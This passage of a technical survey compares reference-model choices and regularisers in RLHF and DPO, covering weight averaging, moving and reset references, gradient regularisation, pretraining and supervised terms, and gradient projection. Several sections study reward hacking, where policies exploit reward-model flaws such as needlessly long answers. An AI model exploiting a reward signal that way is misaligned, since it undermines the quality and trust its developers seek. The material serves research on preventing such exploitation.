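The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so its effect depends on which model that is. The usual frozen SFT model serves both purposes of anchoring, but the penalty on a good answer that the SFT model rarely gives stays high throughout training, even once the policy gives that answer reliably.

| Reference | How developers set it | Main argument for it | Extra cost |
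|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen SFT model | Copy it once, before training | The KL always measures distance from the starting point | None |
| Average of several SFT models | Average their weights once, before training | The average often scores higher than its members | One fine-tuning run per added model |
| Moving average of the policy | Blend in a little of the policy after every step | The policy can keep improving, at a limited speed | A weight update at every step |
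| Periodic reset | Copy the policy into the reference every so many steps | Each round builds on the last | Often more training steps |
| Fresh start in each round | Return policy and reference to the SFT model, with a new reward model | The policy loses any exploits it has learned | A full training run per round |

### Averaging two SFT models

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, keep the reference frozen but try to choose a better one. They fine-tune the same base model twice on the same data, with different random seeds, and average the weights:

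$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{sft},1} + \tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{sft},2}$$

The policy starts as the first of the two SFT models. Unlike in the usual set-up, its log-ratios are therefore not zero at the start, and the penalty pulls it towards the average from the first step.

Averaging is possible because models fine-tuned from the same base model tend to lie in the same low-loss region of weight space, so the points between them also work as models. For both Gemma-7B and Llama2-7B, Chegini and colleagues found that the average reward along the line between two SFT models was highest at the midpoint. With three Llama2 models, points inside the triangle they form scored higher than points outside it.

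They then trained Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B by PPO with each kind of reference, choosing the best $\beta$ for each. On the 500 technical questions of Arena-Hard, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the policies with the averaged reference in 54.0%, 54.4% and 53.7% of comparisons. On test prompts from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for training, it preferred them in 50.7% to 52.4%. The standard error for 500 comparisons is about two percentage points, so no single result is far from a tie, although all nine comparisons in the study favoured the averaged reference. The baseline was also weak, because ordinary PPO often did no better than the SFT model on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a smaller set of conversation questions.

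### A moving average of the policy

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, a method that also merges policies after training, let the reference follow the policy. It starts as the SFT model, and after every step they update it as an exponential moving average of the policy's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + \mu\,\theta_{\text{policy}}, \qquad \mu = 0.01$$

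After $t$ steps, the SFT weights' share of the reference is $(1-\mu)^t$. In a 9,000-step run, that share falls to half after 69 steps and to 0.7% after 500.

The quadratic approximation of the KL shows why updating the reference loosens the constraint. If the reward gradient $g$ stays constant and the reference is frozen, the policy stops at a displacement $d = F^{-1}g/\beta$ from the SFT weights, where the reward and penalty gradients balance. With a moving reference, the policy settles at the same displacement $d$ from the reference, and both then move by $\mu d$ at each step. At $\mu = 0.01$, the policy moves a further $d$ every 100 steps, so the penalty limits how fast it moves but no longer limits its total distance from the SFT weights.

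Ramé and colleagues call this automatic annealing. They also suggest that the reference acts as a teacher, because an average of recent checkpoints often predicts better than the latest one.

They compared references by training Gemma 7B with REINFORCE. With the frozen SFT model, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for $\beta = 0.1$ and −0.46 for $\beta = 0.01$. With no penalty, the KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run. The moving average at $\beta = 0.1$ reached higher rewards, and the frozen reference at $\beta = 0.01$ matched it only at low KL. (For this comparison the paper gives $\mu$ as 0.1, not the 0.01 of its general set-up.)

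These rewards come from the same reward model used to train the policy, and Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that it is accurate only near the SFT model. In side-by-side comparisons with Mistral and Mixtral models, the policy trained with the moving average alone did about as well as Google's Gemma 7B 1.1 release. This is some independent evidence of the policy's quality, but it does not isolate the effect of the reference model.

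A moving average does not guarantee stable training either. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use one at Google DeepMind to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their online algorithm penalizes the KL from the reference to the policy, the opposite of the usual direction, and updates both the reward model and the policy after each batch of 64 prompts. With the moving average alone, performance rose and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but reduced performance. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the number that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ for each answer.

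### Updating the reference in DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, apply the same idea to offline preference training. Their soft update blends a share $\alpha$ of the policy into the reference after every step, and their hard update copies the whole policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. They call DPO with either update TR-DPO, for "trust region", and also apply the updates to two related losses, IPO and KTO.

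In DPO, updating the reference changes how much each pair contributes to the gradient. A pair's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m = \beta(d_w - d_l)$ is the reward margin and $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the log-ratios of policy to reference probability for the preferred and rejected answers. At a margin of 4 this weight is 0.018, so the pair contributes little. Copying the policy into the reference resets both log-ratios to zero and the weight to 0.5.

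Gorbatovski and colleagues expect updating the reference model during training to reduce overoptimisation. Ordinary DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair and moves it to answers outside the dataset. They suspect that the loss then becomes too flat for training to reverse the shift, and that a new reference restores its curvature. In a small artificial problem, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, and TR-DPO reduced the probability of those sequences.

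They also trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, starting from their own SFT model ("Base" below) or from Meta's instruction-tuned model ("Instruct"). The table gives win rates in per cent, corrected for answer length on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| DPO, soft update | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
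| DPO, hard update | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| IPO, soft update | 29.5 | 19.4 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
| IPO, hard update | 28.1 | 21.1 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| KTO, soft update | 14.7 | 14.9 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| KTO, hard update | 16.5 | 14.3 | 41.3 | 30.9 |

Nearly every number improves, some by a lot. The rows for the unmodified methods come from an earlier paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated, so small differences mean little.

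The right update rate varies greatly between settings. The Llama runs used $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\tau = 32$. When the same researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, the version trained with $\alpha = 0.8$ lost to ordinary DPO in 75.4% of comparisons and won only 19.0%. With $\tau = 64$, it lost 59.6%. Slower updates did slightly better than DPO, with 46.4% wins and 41.8% losses at $\alpha = 0.6$, and 47.4% wins and 42.0% losses at $\tau = 512$.

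Updating the reference model also means that offline training can no longer rely on log-probabilities computed in advance. They go out of date, so the reference model has to stay in memory and process the preference pairs again.

### What resets do in theory

A hard update is also called a reference reset. If each round of training reaches its exact optimum, $k$ rounds with resets give the same policy as one round with a weaker penalty. The best policy for a single round is the reference multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Using each round's result as the next reference gives

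$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{sft}}\,e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{sft}}\,e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \dots, \qquad \pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{sft}}\,e^{kr/\beta} = \pi_{\text{sft}}\,e^{r/(\beta/k)}$$

The last expression is the solution for one round at strength $\beta/k$ with the original SFT model as the reference.

In the three-answer example, with answers A, B and C scoring 0, 1 and 3, three rounds at $\beta = 3$ give the policy that one round gives at $\beta = 1$:

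| | A | B | C | KL from current reference | KL from SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.465 | 0.324 | 0.211 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| After round 2 | 0.312 | 0.304 | 0.384 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| After round 3 | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

The KL from the current reference never exceeds 0.09, while the KL from the SFT model reaches 0.77. Anyone who resets the reference therefore needs to keep the original SFT model and record the KL from it separately.

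An older method, described in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), resets the policy instead. It periodically replaces the policy with its own moving average, which lies between the current policy and the initial model. It then resets the average to the initial model so that the average doesn't slowly drift too.

### Why resets may still raise true quality

By this derivation, a developer could skip the resets and choose a smaller $\beta$. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested that alternative on summaries of Reddit posts. They replaced human judges with an 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled the pairs used to train a separate reward model and judged the final summaries. This let them measure the true reward exactly within the experiment.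 They trained the policies by GRPO and reset the reference every 200 steps. The table gives win rates in per cent against human-written summaries.

| Model | SFT | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

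Resets helped GRPO considerably on three of the four models. For Pythia 1B, none of the fixed $\beta$ values that Ackermann and colleagues tried worked as well as resets. They also compared a run at $\beta = 0.06$ without resets to one at $\beta = 0.3$ with resets, which should be equivalent after five rounds according to the formula. By step 1,200 the trained reward model gave the two policies similar scores, as predicted, but the gold model scored the policy trained with resets significantly higher. Keeping the SFT model as the reference and lowering the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ helped, but less than resetting.

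Their explanation is that resets lead training to flatter optima. A flaw in a reward model often produces a sharp peak, where a trivial change such as unusual formatting raises the score a great deal. True quality should change little between two nearly identical answers. Suppose it can differ by at most $D$, and let $P$ be the share of the policy's answer pairs that are nearly identical and yet differ by more than $K$ in the reward model's score, with $K > D$. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's answers must then exceed that of the true reward by at least

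$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(D)\big)^2\,P$$

With $D = 0.5$, $K = 2$ and $P = 0.1$, the excess is at least 0.013. A policy on a flat part of the reward surface produces few such pairs, which removes this source of error.

Measurements on Pythia 1B fit the explanation. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm fell, as did the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers and the sharpness, which Ackermann and colleagues measured as the largest drop in reward over 32 random changes to the weights. The next round then began in a region where the reward model was more accurate. This is why Ackermann and colleagues continue training after the reward stops rising, and why longer rounds generally worked better, though they took more compute.

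The proof assumes a continuous space of answers and a Gaussian policy, and language models have neither. Some of the benefit of resets could also come from how the KL penalty is estimated. Ackermann and colleagues put the penalty in the loss, using the TRL library's standard estimate. If that estimate is $k_3$, as in nearly all GRPO code, its gradient is that of the opposite KL divergence, for which $k$ rounds at $\beta$ are not equivalent to one round at $\beta/k$.

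Resets did little for DPO in these experiments, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues report large gains. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks that a flatter solution could avoid.

### Penalising the gradient directly

If flatness is what helps, training can aim for it without a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues drop the KL penalty and subtract a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the average reward. Let $L$ be the negative of the average reward. At each step they calculate the gradient $g = \nabla L(\theta)$, take a tiny trial step, calculate the gradient $g' = \nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon g)$ there, and update the weights with

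$$g + \gamma\,\frac{g'-g}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-3}$$

The correction is large on a sharp peak, where the gradient changes quickly, and nearly vanishes on a plateau, where $g'$ is almost equal to $g$. Both gradients use the same sampled answers, so the correction adds little computing time. In one set of runs on mathematics problems, it increased the time for each weight update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step.

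They tested this on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the win rate against reference answers was 26.3% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised it to 44.2% with no regularisation, 49.2% with resets, 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation led the KL penalty by less than two points for the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. When they repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline with other seeds, gradient regularisation did best with the two less accurate reward models, and resets did best with the most accurate one, at 42.4% against 40.2%.

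The difference was larger when the reward was easy to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with another language model of the same size scoring its answers. Without regularisation, its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation, although neither penalty was tuned for this task.

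Gradient regularisation has two weaknesses as a replacement for an anchor. It could favour a reward-model error that is broad and flat, as a general preference for long answers might be. It also uses no information about the SFT model, so it does not directly protect that model's other abilities. The win rates do not measure whether those abilities survived.

### Two references at once

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, combine a fixed and a moving reference. PPO already limits each update to a small distance from the current policy $\pi_t$, while the KL penalty keeps the policy near the SFT model. As these two models move apart, He and colleagues argue, few policies are close to both. They therefore replace the separate limits with a weighted sum:

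$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\big] - \beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big)$$

$A$ is the advantage, the reward minus its average for the prompt, and $\alpha$ is the share of the penalty that goes to the SFT model. The sum acts like a single penalty towards a blend of the two models, and its best policy is

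$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\;e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

Repeating this step shows how the method differs from resets. If every step reached its exact optimum and the advantages kept their scale, the policy after $t$ steps would be

$$\pi_t \propto \pi_{\text{sft}}\,e^{c_t r}, \qquad c_t = \frac{1-(1-\alpha)^t}{\alpha\beta}$$

The exponent $c_t$ rises towards a limit of $1/(\alpha\beta)$, so the policy approaches the solution for a frozen SFT reference at strength $\alpha\beta$. When $\alpha = 0$, the method resets the reference at every step, and $c_t = t/\beta$ grows without limit. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 3$, setting $\alpha = 1/3$ makes the policy converge to the frozen-reference solution for $\beta = 1$, while resetting indefinitely makes it converge to always answering C.

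With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as judge, adding the second penalty to PPO raised the win rate over the starting model on a helpfulness dataset from 80.9% to 88.4%, or to 90.4% when PPO's usual clipping was kept. In direct comparison, these two versions beat ordinary PPO 58.5% and 60.4% of the time.

The main algorithm, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), replaces the policy gradient with weighted supervised fine-tuning. It samples answers from the current policy and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to

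$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, an answer's weight is multiplied by 0.63 if the policy gives that answer 100 times as often as the SFT model does. In tests starting from Qwen2-7B, DAR beat the starting model in an average of 92.4% of comparisons across summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, against 85.2% for GRPO. Most of DAR's lead came from summaries (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two methods were level on harmlessness. With Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model and GPT-5.1 as the judge, DAR averaged 82.6% and the next best algorithm averaged 76.7%. DAR's lead was smaller in a test with a reward model trained on human preferences. It won 54.2% of comparisons with its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, against 52.3% for the next best method.

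He and colleagues also report more reward at a given KL, but for DAR they plot the weighted sum of the two divergences. One of the two references is the current policy, so this sum is smaller than the KL from the SFT model. The plots therefore do not compare the methods at equal distance from the SFT model.

The implementation also caps the weight, and a cap of 20 worked best. At $\beta = 0.05$, one of the values tested, $e^{A/\beta}$ reaches 20 when an answer is only 0.15 standard deviations above average, so the cap removes most of the SFT term's effect for clearly better answers. The term still mattered. Lowering $\alpha$ improved performance and lengthened the answers, but at $\alpha = 0$ the policy began to exploit the reward with needlessly long answers, 8% of which never reached an end marker.

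### Starting again in each round

Some developers collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model and run reinforcement learning again. They have to choose which model the policy starts from in each round, as well as which model it stays close to. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared three starting points over four rounds: the SFT model, the previous round's final policy, and a weighted average of that policy and the model it started from in that round. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy with PPO, using reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

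Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200. By the fourth, the reward model had been trained on all the comparisons so far, and policies restarted from the SFT model kept positive gold scores even at high KL. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy did not recover from early overoptimisation. It overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Averaging gave steady improvement, but the worst seeds did not recover. It worked better with the larger reward model.

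The KL coefficient in all these runs was only 0.0001, so the failure of the continued policies shows how hard it is to recover from a round with a weak penalty. A stronger penalty might have prevented the damage. Restarting discards good changes along with bad ones. Asghari and colleagues found that restarting from the SFT model every 400 batches, with a reward model retrained on all the data so far, did much better than a single round. Restarting more often worked even better, but each restart repeats the training, and they developed their online algorithm to avoid this repetition.

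### Drift without limit

A moving reference can follow the policy arbitrarily far from the supervised fine-tuned model. As the number of resets grows, $\beta/k$ goes to zero and the policy eventually gives only the highest-scoring answer, whether or not that score is right. A moving-average reference leads to the same result, because the penalty has no gradient when the policy and the reference coincide, so training can stop only where the reward gradient is also zero.

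Gorbatovski and colleagues reply that moving away from the SFT model is not bad in itself if the answers improve. They had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL from the original SFT model, updating the reference made little difference. At higher KL, the scores of ordinary DPO, IPO and KTO began to fall, while the versions with updates scored higher at the same KL and reached a higher peak. Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues support this reply, since policies trained with resets earned more true reward than those held to the SFT model by any fixed $\beta$.

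Both results come from runs of limited length, so neither rules out a later decline. A developer can limit the drift by fixing the number of resets in advance, since $\beta/k$ then gives the equivalent penalty strength, or by keeping part of the penalty on the SFT model, as He and colleagues do. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's own answers addresses a different part of the problem, because it trains the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy now gives.

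None of these replies addresses the concern about lost abilities. A fresh reward model can make high scores trustworthy again, but only on the training prompts. Ramé and colleagues treat the KL from the SFT model as a measure of forgetting, and training with a moving reference no longer penalises that KL. Anyone who uses a moving reference therefore has to check separately, during training, whether the model has kept the SFT model's abilities.

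## Combining the reward gradient with a supervised gradient

A KL penalty can miss abilities that the training prompts never use. Developers can protect such abilities more directly by training on examples of them during reinforcement learning. The simplest way is to add two gradients:

$$g = g_r + \lambda\,g_s, \qquad g_s = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{S}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

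Here $g_r$ is the reward gradient, including the gradient of any KL penalty. The supervised gradient $g_s$ raises the probability of the example answers in a dataset $\mathcal{S}$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $g_s$.

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo et al., 2025) shows that adding $\lambda g_s$ is the same as penalising $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathcal{S}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $p_{\mathcal{S}}$ is the distribution the examples come from. If the SFT model wrote the examples, this would be the opposite KL penalty, the one that $k_3$ in the loss applies. Pretraining text instead pulls the policy towards the base model, and answers from a stronger model pull it towards that model.

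### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues added a pretraining term to PPO in 2022 and called the result PPO-ptx. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

with $\beta=0.02$ and $\gamma=27.8$. For each minibatch, they computed the PPO gradient, then the pretraining gradient, and accumulated both in the same buffer. They used eight pretraining examples for every answer that the policy sampled, which roughly doubled the training time. With only four, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, human ratings looked better in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long.

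The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT model | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading comprehension (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, sensible continuations (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

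Compared with the SFT model, PPO-ptx removed the performance loss on SQuADv2 and translation and most of the loss on DROP. The HellaSwag score had fallen during supervised fine-tuning, not during PPO. The comparison is approximate because the policies started from a separate SFT model whose training data already included 10% pretraining text. Without solved examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx still scored lower than GPT-3, with 59.9 against 64.3 on SQuADv2 and 15.2 against 27.5 on DROP.

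On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, any pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ of 20 or more recovered the SQuADv2 and DROP scores, but raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, did not. The KL penalty was still useful alongside the pretraining term, since human ratings were best with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

Adding the pretraining term changed labelers' overall preferences little, but it undid some of the benefits of PPO. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the largest model's share of true answers fell from 75.5% to 71.2%. When the prompt also told the model to decline to answer unless it was certain, the share fell from 94.4% to 61.0%. Internet text contains the misconceptions the benchmark tests for, so training on more of it may bring them back.

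The protection also weakened as training continued. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and gradually fell below them.

### A supervised term in the DPO loss

In DPO, a developer can add a supervised term on the preferred answers:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

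The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and that of the rejected one by 30. The reward margin rises from 0 to 2, and the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. At $\lambda=0.1$, the supervised term adds 1.0, so the total loss rises. At $\lambda=0.05$, it adds 0.5, so the total loss still falls.

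For a pair with margin $m$, each update moves the weights in the direction

$$\big(\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\lambda\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

The DPO weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, while the supervised weight $\lambda$ stays fixed. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the two weights are equal at the start of training, when $m=0$. Once a pair's margin reaches 4, the supervised weight is 28 times as large as the DPO weight, so training on that pair is little more than supervised fine-tuning on its preferred answer.

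This term covers only the prompts in the preference data. A developer who wants to protect other abilities has to add other examples, and these can dilute the preference training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by DPO on 10,000 safety samples. This raised its score for resisting harmful requests on StrongREJECT from 56.6 to 97.7, but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 67.3 to 41.2. Mixing in 10,000 samples of general data kept the IFEval score at 64.5, but the StrongREJECT score then reached only 57.3, almost no improvement. A smaller share of general data might give a better balance between the two scores.

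### Weights that change during training

Two methods from 2025, CHORD and HPT, vary the balance between the supervised and reward losses. Their main tests used reasoning and tool-use tasks with automatically checked answers, and neither method used a reward model trained on human preferences.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues at Alibaba introduced CHORD in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025). It minimises $(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, and in its first version $\lambda$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with example solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On problems from the AMC competitions, CHORD scored 60.8%, compared with 52.1% for reinforcement learning alone and 58.4% for reinforcement learning after the best supervised stage. A fixed $\lambda$ of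 0.02 gave no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone, and fixed values of 0.1 and 0.5 did worse than 0.02.

The supervised gradient from these examples pulls the policy away from its starting point and towards a very different style, because DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens and the original model's answers averaged 659. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, this version of CHORD scored 43.3%, compared with 45.8% for reinforcement learning alone.

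A second version keeps $\lambda$ at 0.1 and multiplies each example token's loss by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's current probability for that token. It raised the AMC score to 62.5% and the MMLU-Pro score to 56.2%. The weight is 0.25 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 0.01 for one with probability 0.01, so the examples have little effect where they differ most from the policy. This helps when the examples come from another model, but it is the wrong choice for keeping the policy close to the SFT model. If the probability of a token from an SFT answer has dropped to 0.01, that is a sign of forgetting, and this weighting hardly corrects it. Zhang and colleagues also found that both versions beat reinforcement learning alone on medical questions whose answers can't be checked automatically.

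Lv and colleagues' hybrid post-training (HPT) chooses between the two losses for each question. The policy samples eight answers to the question. If the share of correct answers is above a threshold, training uses the reward loss. Otherwise, it uses supervised learning on an example solution. The threshold is 0 for Qwen models and 2/8 for Llama. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.7% with HPT and 46.5% with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.2% with HPT, 9.6% with GRPO and 5.9% with supervised fine-tuning.

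At a threshold of 0, HPT uses supervised learning only when all eight answers are wrong. GRPO would learn nothing from such a question because it compares the answers' scores with one another, and here they are all equal. The two losses therefore never both contribute a gradient on the same question. Using HPT with a learned reward model would require a new threshold, because the reward model's scores have no natural zero and no cutoff between right and wrong answers. One option would be to compare the scores of the policy's answers with the score of the example answer.

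### When the gradients conflict

Any two objectives can be added together, even if their gradients point in different directions. Lv and colleagues argue that supervised and reinforcement learning have no intrinsic conflict because both gradients belong to one objective. But at the sum's maximum, $g_r=-\lambda g_s$, so the gradients point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero.

Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because a small step along either one then makes the other objective worse. Take a model with two weights, a reward gradient $g_r=(3,-1)$ and a supervised gradient $g_s=(-1,2)$. Their dot product is $3\times(-1)+(-1)\times2=-5$. Projection removes the part of the reward gradient that opposes the supervised one:

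$$g_r'=g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s=(3,-1)-\frac{-5}{5}\,(-1,2)=(2,1)$$

The new direction is orthogonal to $g_s$. The table shows the first-order change in each objective, per unit of step size, for several possible updates.

| Update | Direction | Change in reward | Change in supervised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient alone | (3, −1) | +10 | −5 |
| Sum with $\lambda=0.5$ | (2.5, 0) | +7.5 | −2.5 |
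| Projected reward gradient | (2, 1) | +5 | 0 |
| Projected reward gradient plus supervised gradient | (1, 3) | 0 | +5 |
| Reward gradient plus projected supervised gradient | (3.5, 0.5) | +10 | −2.5 |

In this example, projecting the reward gradient halves the immediate gain in reward. The fraction lost is, in general, the square of the cosine between the two gradients, and the cosine here is −0.71. The projected gradient is a weighted sum of the two gradients, in which $g_s$ has a weight of $-g_r\cdot g_s/\|g_s\|^2$, recalculated at every training step. Here the weight is 1, so the projected gradient equals $g_r+g_s$.

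The projection fully protects the supervised loss only for an infinitely small step. Suppose the supervised loss has a second derivative of 4 in every direction. A step of 0.1 times the original reward gradient raises that loss by 0.7, of which 0.5 is the first-order effect and 0.2 comes from curvature. A step of 0.1 times the projected gradient raises it by 0.1, all of it from curvature. Ten such steps without recalculating the supervised gradient would raise it by 10, because this increase grows with the square of the distance.

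The optimiser can also undo part of the projection. Adam, the usual choice, rescales the gradient of each weight separately. If it halves the second component, the step becomes (2, 0.5). The dot product of this step with $g_s$ is −1, so the supervised objective gets worse again. In practice, $g_s$ comes from a small batch, so the projection protects other examples only to the extent that their gradients are similar to $g_s$.

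### Which gradient to project

Projection gives priority to the gradient it leaves unchanged, which in *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the safety gradient. The setting is a company that lets customers fine-tune a safe model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. SafeGrad uses no reward model. At each step, it calculates one gradient on the customer's task and another on a batch drawn from 100 trusted safety examples. If the two conflict, it projects the task gradient, and then it adds the safety gradient.

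The researchers measured only mild conflicts between the two gradients. The cosine between them was 0.02 when the customer's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Even at −0.16, projection reduces immediate progress on the customer's task by less than 3%. The researchers fine-tuned three models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with between 5% and 25% harmful data, and averaged the results.

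| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, SafeGrad | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.4% | 4.0% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1% | 2.9% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 95.0% |

Projection accounts for only part of the reduction in harmful answers. With 20% harmful data, mixing the safety examples into the customer's data left 32.7% of Gemma's answers harmful. Projection with an ordinary supervised safety loss reduced this to 11.7%, and replacing that loss with a KL divergence from the original model reduced it to 4.4%. Giving the safety examples their own batch at every step also increases their weight, which may explain part of the drop from 32.7% to 11.7%. Memory multiplied by time was about twice that of ordinary fine-tuning for the supervised version and nearly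 four times for the KL version.

With small enough steps, this kind of update never worsens the protected objective and keeps improving it until that objective's gradient is zero. The weight on the protected gradient therefore affects the speed of training more than the final balance. When Yi and colleagues varied this weight from 0.5 to 100, the share of harmful answers stayed between 3.4% and 4.4%, and accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%.

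The equivalent in RLHF would be to project the reward gradient to protect the supervised examples. This suits a small set of examples that demonstrate abilities the model must not lose. It suits a large set of ordinary SFT answers less well, because preference training is meant to change how the model answers such prompts, and giving the old answers strict priority could block the improvement.

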